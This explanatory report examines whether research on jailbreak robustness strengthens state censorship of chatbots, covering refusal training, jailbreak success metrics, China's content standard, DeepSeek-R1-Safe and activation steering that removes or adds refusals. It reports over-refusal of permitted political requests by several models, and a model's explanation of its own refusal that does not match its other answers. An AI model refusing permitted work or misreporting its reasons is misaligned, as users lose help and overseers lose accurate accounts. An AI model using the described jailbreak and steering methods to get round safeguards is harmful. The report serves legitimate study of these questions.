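# Does research on jailbreak robustness make state censorship of chatbots harder to bypass?

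## What a refusal, a jailbreak and robustness are, and the claim in dispute

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. This training does little to make the model treat a request for a nerve agent differently from a request for a soup recipe, so developers add restrictions. A refusal is when the chatbot, because of these restrictions, declines to answer a question or help with a task.

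Research on refusals deals mostly with crime, weapons, self-harm and similar dangers. Some governments also require chatbots to withhold political information. Developers in China, for example, have to keep their chatbots from discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The two kinds of refusal can look much alike to a user. Researchers put great effort into making refusals that people cannot bypass through prompting, and the dispute is over whether that effort also makes censorship harder to bypass.

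### How a chatbot comes to refuse

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Ball and Hackemann for the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the techniques by when they act. Before training, developers can remove documents from the training text by keyword, by web domain, or with a second model that judges each page. The model cannot repeat material it never read, unless later training or the user supplies it. This filtering is the most thorough technique and the most expensive, because developers who change their minds have to train the model again from the start.

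Chatbots usually learn to say "I can't help with that" in a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of several answers they prefer, a "reward model" learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the chatbot's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to favour answers that score well. If people prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the chatbot learns to refuse. Other methods use written principles or policies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of principles, and developers use the resulting preferences in training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason through a written policy before it answers.

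Developers also put controls around the running service. They place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of each conversation, and many add classifiers, which are separate models that check what goes in or comes out and block whatever breaks the rules. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of such outer layers, that these do not change the chatbot's weights. An attacker therefore has to get the exchange past the outer layer and also get the model to produce the forbidden content.

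### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input written to get a model to produce what it would refuse if the user asked directly. For example, it may present the request as role-play or put it into code. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's response changes when the form of a request changes but its intent does not. Robustness is how reliably a model keeps refusing despite such attempts. Training for robustness teaches the model to refuse a disguised request as it would the plain one.

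Wang and colleagues put the attacker's problem in one line. The attacker looks for the prompt P that maximises

Pr[ JUDGE(R, G) = True ]

where R is the model's response to P, G is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a test of whether R achieves G. (Responses vary from run to run, which is why a probability appears.) They describe G as a harmful objective, but the expression would read the same if G were a truthful biography of a dissident.

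### Measuring robustness

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten American and Chinese models and distinguished three rates. The native refusal rate is the share of requests a model refuses when asked plainly. The attack success rate is the share of target requests for which an attempted bypass obtains the content. The conditional attack success rate is the same share, counted only among requests the model refused at first.

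Suppose two models each receive the same 100 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when asked plainly | 90 | 40 |
| Of those, obtained by an attack | 72 | 4 |
| Native refusal rate | 90% | 40% |
| Conditional attack success rate | 80% | 10% |
| Attack success rate, all requests | 82% | 64% |

Model A refuses plain requests more than twice as often as Model B, so it looks stricter to anyone who only asks plainly. When a user pushes, though, Model A withholds 18 answers and Model B withholds 36. The successes in the bottom row include requests that each model answers without any attack, 10 for A and 60 for B. This makes B look weak, although only four of its 64 answers required a bypass.

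Real models can resemble Model A. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search, with up to 64 attempts per request, on requests about authoritarian politics. The search obtained answers to 74.5% of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. Across all the models, strictness and robustness were essentially unrelated. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against treating them as estimates of what real users would obtain.

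Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 hazardous requests, plainly and then in disguise, to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the "Resilience Gap". The three smaller models became about 21 points less safe, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may really be robust, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised prompts. They may also have been trained in a way that leads them to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless content. Such training would cause over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the rules allow, which makes a model less useful even if it is more robust.

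Success rates from different studies are seldom comparable. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published figures, partly because one study counts any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while another counts only answers that deliver the harmful content. Many responses fall between refusal and full compliance. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a response that expresses disapproval and then helps as a "partial refusal". The MLCommons evaluators give separate scores for whether a response treats the act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help, so condemning the act does not offset giving instructions for it.

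Some responses to political requests are hard to classify because they fall between refusing and answering. These deflections avoid a request without openly refusing it, for instance by repeating an official position. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, deflections made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. If an attack turns an open refusal into a slogan, it has failed to get an answer, but a scorer that checks only for refusals would count it as a success.

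### The rule and the means of enforcing it

A content policy sets out what a model must not produce, and a control mechanism is the technique that enforces the policy, whatever its content. Ball and Hackemann call the methods of alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, "purpose-agnostic tools". A team that uses human ratings can change what its chatbot refuses by briefing the raters differently, and the change is even easier for a team that works from written guidelines, because it can edit them directly.

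Testers rely on the same separation. Maple and colleagues treat the hazard (what harm could result) and the attack (how someone tries to bring it about) as independent, so that testers can try one attack against every hazard. They also keep the scale for scoring responses and the thresholds for a violation in separate documents, so they can revise either alone. A censor's list of forbidden subjects could in principle replace the hazard categories. The separation does not show whether the mechanism would enforce that list as well as it enforces a ban on weapons advice.

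### Safety refusals and political refusals

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a reference set of models from other developers, and distinguished two kinds of restriction. They use "global censorship" for requests that R1 and all the reference models refuse, such as those for instructions for weapons and cyberattacks, and "local censorship" for those where R1 holds back but the others answer, such as questions about Taiwan's independence movement.

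From here on, a safety refusal means a refusal to answer a request that developers in most countries treat as harmful, which corresponds to global censorship. A political refusal means a refusal to answer a request because it is politically sensitive, when models from other countries will answer it. This matches "local censorship" only loosely, because Naseh and colleagues also use that term for slanted and false answers. Yadav and colleagues study only explicit refusals, not omission or selective framing.

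A refusal on a politically sensitive subject is not necessarily political. When Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, even OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. Comparing similar requests about different countries gives better evidence. In a test by Yadav and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums to boost Taiwan's claims to sovereignty, but it offered steps for challenging the European Union's authority on behalf of France's claims.

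Lawful political organising in China does not clearly fit either definition. Liu and colleagues wrote requests as an ordinary citizen asking for help with peaceful, legal political activity, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in foreign democracies. American models refused 22.9% and 0.0%, respectively. Almost all the requests that American models refused were for help organising other people, as in a petition drive. They rarely refused to help someone express an opinion alone.

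Most American models answer, so there is no industry-wide agreement that such help is harmful, and the refusal is hardly "global". But some American models refuse, so it is not purely "local" either. They may refuse because a developer wanted to protect users from arrest, or because a model learned caution about China from its training text. The experiment recorded only what the models did, so it does not explain the refusals. Classifying this refusal by comparing models will therefore give different results depending on which models are compared.

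### The claim

The worry that language models could help censors predates the present argument. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raised the possibility that states could use them to monitor and suppress people's communications, which existing automated tools do mostly by matching keywords, and urged researchers to guard against such misuse. Ball and Hackemann extend the worry to the chatbot's own answers, arguing that whoever perfects the safeguards also improves a tool for controlling information. Their argument has the following steps.

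1. The methods that make refusals robust accept any content policy.
2. Developers under censorship law apply those methods to political content.
3. The users whom that censorship binds depend on jailbreaks to get the content from chatbots.
4. So better methods make state censorship of chatbots harder to bypass.

The step about content policies is a technical claim, which Ball and Hackemann defend by asking what a censor could do with each of filtering, training and service-level controls. The step about developers is a claim about what companies do with research. The existence of a law is not enough to establish it, because a firm might satisfy its regulator with a crude keyword filter and never use the latest robustness training.

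The clearest statement of the step about users comes from people who would stop alignment research altogether, whose view Ball and Hackemann report without adopting. They see jailbreaks as a kind of "freedom insurance", much as virtual private networks get people past blocked websites. How much anyone relies on jailbreaks depends partly on the alternatives, which a state can reduce by blunter means, such as keeping foreign chatbots out. It also depends on what the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls friction, which is control that works by making information harder to reach, but not impossible. If a small obstacle already turns most people away, greater robustness mainly affects the determined few who would have tried again.

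A stronger version of the claim is that robustness research helps the censor and the safety engineer equally. The numbered steps do not establish this, because they do not show that the gain is the same size in both cases. For example, a training method could cut the conditional attack success rate from 80% to 20% on weapons requests, but only from 80% to 60% on political requests. Every step would still hold and censorship would be harder to bypass, but the drop would be three times as large for weapons requests. Political requests could just as easily see the larger drop.

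Uneven gains would not be surprising. Even among the ordinary safety categories that Maple and colleagues tested, jailbreaks raised unsafe responses most for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods serve both purposes, which could be true even if they serve one much better than the other. Even if the gains in points were equal, a point might not be as useful to a censor as to someone guarding a weapons recipe.

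## The political answers chatbots are required to withhold

China's content rules for chatbots start with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a central government regulation that took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and lists content that other laws already prohibit. The list begins with inciting subversion, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, inciting separatism and undermining social stability, followed by terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

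The Measures hold the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so a company cannot easily blame a user who coaxed an answer out of its chatbot. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules.

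Article 14 gives companies a reason to care about jailbreaks, although the Measures never mention them. If users circulate a trick that gets a chatbot to discuss Tiananmen, the company has to retrain the model, no matter how well it did in earlier tests.

### From the law to a list of 31 risks

Article 4 does not specify which questions a chatbot should refuse. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, began to address this in February 2024 with its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. TC260 told providers to run a set of tests before filing and to submit the results. A company could run the tests itself as long as its senior managers signed the report.

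The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its title begins with *Cybersecurity Technology* in the May 2026 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix A lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples |
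|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

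The first group follows Article 4 almost word for word. It has no separate heading for politics, so harming the "national image" appears in the same short list as promoting violence.

The 31 types of risk do not include weapons by name. A recipe for a nerve agent might fall under promoting terrorism or endangering another person's health, but a developer would have to make that connection. Under the 2024 document, providers were supposed to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this was in a section of general provisions, outside the list of risks that the tests covered, and the 2025 standard has no such section. The standard therefore does not distinguish safety refusals from political refusals, and it describes the political items in more detail than the dangers that dominate safety research elsewhere.

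The vocabulary also makes the distinction hard to see, because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". The drafters' English title uses "security", while CSET mostly uses "safety" because it takes the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. In English, then, "safety fine-tuning" includes training a model not to harm the national image. When a Chinese developer reports that a method improved a model's safety, readers can't tell from the word alone whether the model got better at withholding bomb recipes, arguments for Taiwanese independence, or both.

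### How the list gets into a model

The state supplies the categories, and the company has to work out what belongs in them. The standard does not mention Tiananmen or any dissident by name. Its Appendix B describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks. The company updates this library at least weekly. It also writes its own test questions, which it updates at least monthly, and employs monitors whose duties include keeping up with national policies.

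Training can then work much as it does for any other content policy. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and test it again. It also suggests fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Annotators should label these examples according to written rules that cover all 31 risks. This is the briefing of raters that Ball and Hackemann described. Companies must also filter their training data and act against users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

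The standard makes it harder for a company to rely on a crude keyword filter without changing the model. It requires at least 90% of "model-generated content" to be free of the 31 risks, and it defines that content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A model could therefore fail even if an outer filter blocked every forbidden answer. The standard separately requires developers to check what users type with keywords, classifiers or similar means, so they need controls both inside and outside the model.

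Some of the institutions that build and study Chinese models also helped to decide how to test them for forbidden political content. About 40 organisations took part in drafting the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek did not help draft the 2024 version. The list of names does not show who wrote which clause.

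It is less clear how strictly regulators apply these requirements. CSET's translators doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and models are replaced quickly. The agencies also label both appendices "for reference". In 2024, the list of risks was a binding part of the document, and the refusal test was in the main text. The 90% floor is still in the main text, but the numbers for the refusal test now appear only in Appendix B.

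### What the refusal test measures

The main text requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others. Appendix B turns this rule and the 90% floor into three tests.

| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
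| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model passes if at most 100 of its 1,000 answers in each check are unacceptable, it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, and it refuses at most 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The refusal thresholds are the same as in 2024.

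A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second test and probably pass the first as well, since a bare refusal contains hardly anything to object to. But it would fail the third test, which measures over-refusal. That test's questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot meet the standard by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

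The 95% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each kind of risk, so a model can do badly on one risk and still pass. The forbidden questions must cover 17 risks (the eight in the core-values group and the nine kinds of discrimination), with at least 20 questions for each. Suppose a bank of 500 contains only 20 questions on separatism. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. The model could answer all 12 and still pass, because the pass mark allows it to answer 15 of the 300.

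The political share of the sample can also be small. If the 300 questions are spread evenly over the 17 risks, about 53 concern the three most plainly political ones: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or unrest. If all 15 permitted mistakes fell among those 53, the model would refuse only 72% of them. The pass mark would allow this, though a company worried about the regulator would presumably avoid it.

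A pass also depends on questions that the developer wrote. The developer may have trained the model on similar or even identical questions, because no clause requires training and test questions to be different. A pass therefore shows that the model refuses most of the forbidden questions its developer thought of, when someone asks them roughly as the developer expected.

That is the native refusal rate, which is weak evidence of robustness because the tester never has to disguise a refused question and ask it again. Suppose two models each refuse 285 of the 300 questions. A determined user might then get 10 of those answers from the first model and 212 from the second, yet both would have the same score. The figure of 212 comes from applying the 74.5% success rate that Liu and colleagues found for Chinese models in English to the 285 refusals. It is an illustration rather than an estimate,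 because their requests were not the ones in any company's test bank.

The word "obviously" also makes it unclear whether the refusal rule covers disguised requests, since people disguise a request to hide its purpose. Read literally, the rule puts a well-disguised request among the "other questions" that the chatbot has to answer, although the answer must still be free of the 31 risks. A successful jailbreak would then count against the 90% floor but might not count against the refusal rule.

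Developers may include disguised questions in the question bank for training, which the standard describes as a collection of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A jailbreak fits that description. Providers must also monitor inputs for malicious attacks, including "adversarial attacks", a term that can cover jailbreaks. Evaluators check this requirement by reviewing the company's monitoring system, detection methods and logs, but they do not have to attack the model themselves. A regulator who wanted to know how well a chatbot resists attacks would have to go beyond the procedure in Appendix B.

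### Answers that avoid a refusal

A chatbot has to answer some questions about Chinese politics, so the content of its answers matters as much as whether it refuses. The standard does not define a refusal, and an answer that repeats the official position can pass all three tests.

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University put 145 sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models, according to the news report *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026). When they asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites, and answered that the authorities "manage the internet in accordance with the law" (Euronews, 2026).

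DeepSeek's model gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while no Western model exceeded 10%. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were at 8%, within the Western range. The amount of misinformation evidently varies among companies under the same law, so the law cannot be the only influence on what their models say. An evasive answer can also be harder for a user to deal with than a refusal, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

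### Political refusals outside China

Models from other countries avoid political subjects too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when the question was in Russian or concerned someone born in Russia. Some of their refusals used identical wording for different questions. Noels and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate filter blocked the answer, whereas a refusal with its own wording more likely comes from the model's training. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when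 asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American censorship law requires this, so a company can evidently choose to limit its chatbot's answers about domestic politics for its own reasons.

Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out facts that most other models mentioned. Counting only refusals would therefore make it look open. The evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on refusals, because Wenxiaoyan's answers were among the shortest and the panel of models used to determine which facts an answer should mention was mostly Western. Some refusals may also reflect a lack of information about minor politicians rather than censorship. The models date from 2024, and Noels and colleagues do not claim to know whether any developer intended the patterns they found.

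The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested newer models and compared countries more directly. The Board is an independent body that rules on disputes over content on Meta's platforms and is funded by a trust that Meta set up but does not control. In March 2026 it sent the same requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests were about leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board wrote in English from an Australian internet address, switched off the cloud providers' content filters and did not try to jailbreak the models.

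The models refused 34% of requests for protest flyers or satirical limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. For both groups, however, they refused 41% of requests for opinions about leaders and more than 90% of requests for material that justified or joked about violence. They refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that American models refuse mainly when asked to help people organise.

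The average also conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The Oversight Board also gives rates for the models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, but the figures in its text do not match those in its table on Taiwan, so they are best left out.

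Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. Its refusal of a flyer against the Turkish president included the claim that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but its other answers did not follow that rule. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. The Associated Press (2026) described the pattern as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot, but the Board tested the underlying models through interfaces for software developers, and users of the consumer app may see something different.

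Foreign speech laws cannot explain all of the models' refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of them, against an average of 47.5% for the other permissive places. The models may have learned that anything to do with Taiwan is contentious, or that protests in certain places are dangerous. The Board could not determine the cause and lists training data, the later stages of training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

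There is separate evidence that training data can carry one state's censorship into another country's models. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data and found that it can influence what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Noels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Western models avoid topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese.

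If a model picked up its caution in this way, no law required the refusal, no engineer wrote it into a policy, and the developer may not know about it. Robustness training could still make the model's refusal to help with the flyer against Xi Jinping harder to bypass, unless someone first notices the refusal and trains it out.

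## Training a model to keep refusing when a request is disguised

A model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi Jinping may still write it if a user rewords the request. Developers can train a model to keep refusing reworded requests, but most published work on this uses requests about weapons, crime and similar dangers. That work would help a model keep refusing to write the flyer if someone repeated the training with political requests, or if learning to refuse disguised weapons requests also made a model better at refusing disguised political ones.

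### What a censor would have to replace

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, write the answer that the model should give to each, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. For a request x and a desired answer y, training reduces the loss

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after reading x. The loss is large when that probability is low. If x asks for a nerve agent, y is a refusal, and if x asks for soup, y is a recipe. The content policy determines which answer goes with which request, and the formula stays the same whatever the pairing.

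Preference training then compares answers. The reward model r, which scores them, learns by reducing

−log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer's score pulls ahead. Here the policy only determines which answer counts as better. A censor could rank the official position above a flat refusal, and a flat refusal above a frank answer, and the model would learn to deflect without any new technique.

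A model that has seen only plain requests may learn to refuse whenever the words "nerve agent" appear and to comply when a user avoids them. Adversarial training adds disguised requests to the examples. In its ideal form, developers look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of Σ over x of [ max over d in D of L(d(x), refusal) ]

where D is a set of disguises and d(x) is request x in disguise d. In other words, developers find the disguise that works best against the model, train the model to refuse that version, and repeat. Nobody can search every possible disguise, so in practice D contains whatever human testers and automated attacks have found.

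x comes from the policy, and D comes from research on jailbreaks. Safety research could help a censor most directly here, because the role-plays and codes that researchers collected to test weapons refusals can also disguise questions about Tiananmen. But Yadav and colleagues note that keyword censorship has led people to invent new wordings for forbidden subjects, and a collection built around weapons will not contain them. Developers also need to use the policy to identify disguised requests that the model should answer, because without these examples it may learn to refuse anything that looks odd.

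Developers can also train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to work out which rules apply to a request. They show the model the written policy along with the request, and a second model scores the results. The developers then train the model on the best results with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them. They hope that a model trained to work out what an answer could be used for will be harder to fool with a change of wording.

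The reasoning does not have to be elaborate. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that training on safe answers copied from DeepSeek's R1 did little to improve safety until the researchers addressed five risky patterns in the copied material. Short or template-based reasoning then worked about as well as long reasoning. If this also holds for political rules, a censor would not need a detailed justification for each one. That would help, because a rule against "harming the national image" gives a model much less to reason from than a ban on instructions for making nerve agents.

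| Training step | Depends on the content policy | The same under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Which requests get a refusal | The loss and the software |
| Preferences | Which answer counts as better | The design of the reward model |
| Disguised requests | What to refuse and what to answer despite a disguise | Most of the disguises |
| Reasoning over a policy | The policy text and scoring instructions | The procedure for generating, scoring and training |

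Deciding which requests a model should refuse can still be hard. A developer can have a model refuse every request for a nerve agent, but China's standard requires chatbots to answer some questions about the country's political system. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) deals with this kind of boundary. The aim is for a model to refuse the political prompts that a particular operator wants refused, such as requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion, and keep answering the rest.

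The training examples come from the model itself. The tests include political prompts kept out of training, pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and broader collections of harmful requests. Such tests are needed because a model can easily learn to refuse every request. The operator chooses which requests the model should refuse, so the same procedure could enforce a ban on propaganda or on criticising the government.

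### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

The most direct case of transfer is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei and Zhejiang University released in September 2025. They made it by further training R1, whose weights DeepSeek had published, on 1,000 Huawei chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. The university and Huawei's cloud business both helped draft the Chinese standard.

*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe framework"), Zhejiang University and Huawei's description of their own project, lists four stages: building a compliant set of training data, supervised training, reinforcement learning, and evaluation. The training data are in Chinese and English, draw on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", and include reasoning about safety as well as safe replies. The developers therefore used much the same sequence of techniques that safety researchers use for dangerous requests,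 with Chinese law among the sources of the policy. The description does not mention training on disguised requests.

Huawei published its results on WeChat. They are company figures.

| What Huawei tested | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | Nearly 100% |
| Requests disguised by role-play, invented scenarios or codes | 40% |
| Overall "security defence capability" | 83% |

*Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports 14 threat categories and a result of "over 40%" for disguised requests. Huawei said the model performed less than 1% worse than the original R1.

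Reuters opens its story with the model's success at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, but the Huawei statement it quotes covers toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activities together. Neither news report gives a separate result for politics, and the project's own description contains no scores.

The missing breakdown matters little for plain requests. If politics was one of 14 equally weighted categories and the model blocked 99% of plain requests overall, it must have blocked at least 86% of the political ones. For disguised requests, a 40% average is compatible with any block rate for political requests. The model could have blocked all the political requests and about 35% of the others, or no political requests and about 43% of the others.

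The overall score probably depends heavily on the mix of tests. If 83% is an average of nearly 100% on plain requests and 40% on disguised ones, about 72% of the requests were plain. Huawei also claimed a lead of 8 to 15 percent over the original R1 and a large Qwen model under the same conditions. Reuters gives no separate figure for the original R1 on disguised requests, so the 40% could be a big improvement or none.

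By Huawei's own figures, disguised requests succeeded about 60% of the time. Training can make models in this family more resistant than that. *RealSafe-R1-7B* is a much smaller model derived from R1, and its developers report how often it refused malicious requests from StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful prompts.

| | Plain requests | Persuasive rewording | Automated search for rewordings |
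|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.1% | 37.2% | 30.4% |
| After safety training | 99.8% | 98.0% | 89.9% |

These figures also come from developers, and Huawei may have used harder disguises. StrongREJECT tests general harms rather than China's political restrictions, so the 90% might not hold for questions about Tiananmen. But it gives a censor reason to expect that further work could achieve more than 40%.

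China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe for a different model, which does have results by category. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned R1 and six smaller models on about 50,000 examples. Some covered "critical areas such as discrimination and infringement", and others were general reasoning examples meant to preserve the models' abilities. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, the full R1 improved most on inciting separatism, where its accuracy rose by 72 percentage points.

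This could mean that training on one subject improved performance on another, since the description of the data emphasises discrimination and infringement. But the improvement could just as well come from examples about separatism, because the paper does not itemise the data. Recognising forbidden content is also easier to improve than refusing to produce it. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate on risky questions rose only from 60.5% to 68.9%. (The paper's introduction gives this gain as 18.39%, but the figures in its results table differ by 8.39 points.) Zhang and colleagues did not test disguised requests.

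### Does hardening weapons refusals harden political ones?

Huawei set out to restrict political content, but a team that trains its model to withstand jailbreaks about weapons does not. That training affects political refusals only if the two kinds of refusal share some mechanism inside the model.

To refuse a request, a model has to do at least two things: distinguish it from requests it should answer, and then decline. If all refusals depended on one shared mechanism, training against disguised weapons requests would also lower the conditional attack success rate on political requests. Suppressing that mechanism would remove both kinds of refusal, and strengthening it to block political requests would make the model refuse other requests too. If the mechanisms were entirely separate, developers could strengthen or remove either kind of refusal without changing the other.

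Models could also recognise each forbidden subject separately but share one way of declining. The effect of robustness training on censorship would then depend on the disguise. When the disguise hides the subject, a model that has learned to spot a coded reference to a nerve agent may be no better at spotting an allusion to Tiananmen. Other disguises leave the subject visible and pressure the model to comply, and a model that has learned to withstand that pressure could do so on any subject.

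A direct test would train a model to refuse disguised requests using only weapons examples, then test it on disguised political requests. None of the experiments below does this. They look for shared components inside models or compare models' behavior.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They average the points for prompts that the model refuses, then do the same for prompts that it answers, and the line from one average to the other gives a direction. Arditi and colleagues used this method in their 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and found that refusal depends on one such direction.

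Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, refined the method by measuring how strongly a model tends to refuse each prompt x:

refusal(x) = Σ over s of p(s | x) f(s)

Here s is a possible opening of the answer and p(s | x) is its probability. The function f(s) is 1 for a clear refusal, −1 for clear compliance and 0 when the opening could be either. If the model almost always refuses x, the score is near 1. Cyberey and Evans give more weight to prompts with stronger scores when they calculate the direction.

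Researchers used about 2,200 harmful and 2,200 harmless instructions and tested eight open-weight models from American and Chinese developers. Shifting the activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in one direction reduced its average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 0.91 to 0.06. The opposite shift raised the probability for harmless requests from 0.01 to 1.00. Most of the other models responded similarly, although Llama 2 7B reached only 0.47 on the harmless requests.

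The model refused the harmless requests even though they contained nothing it would recognise as forbidden, so the direction seems to control refusal in general rather than the recognition of a particular danger. This suggests that different kinds of refusal share a final stage. If political refusals also use this stage, training that makes it harder to suppress would make them harder to bypass too.

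Whether they do use it is less certain, because the harmful instructions in this experiment came from general safety collections. Cyberey and Evans write that safety training and censorship both aim to prevent outputs that the trainer does not want, but restrictions with the same aim can work differently inside a model. In models trained on R1's outputs, they also found another direction connected with R1's tendency to skip its reasoning on censored topics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the skipping does little to cause refusals. When researchers forced a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries.

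*Refusal Steering* (2025) tried to add political refusals to a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-Next-80B, by changing its activations. The model refused up to 72% of political prompts, with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most general prompts and became largely unusable.

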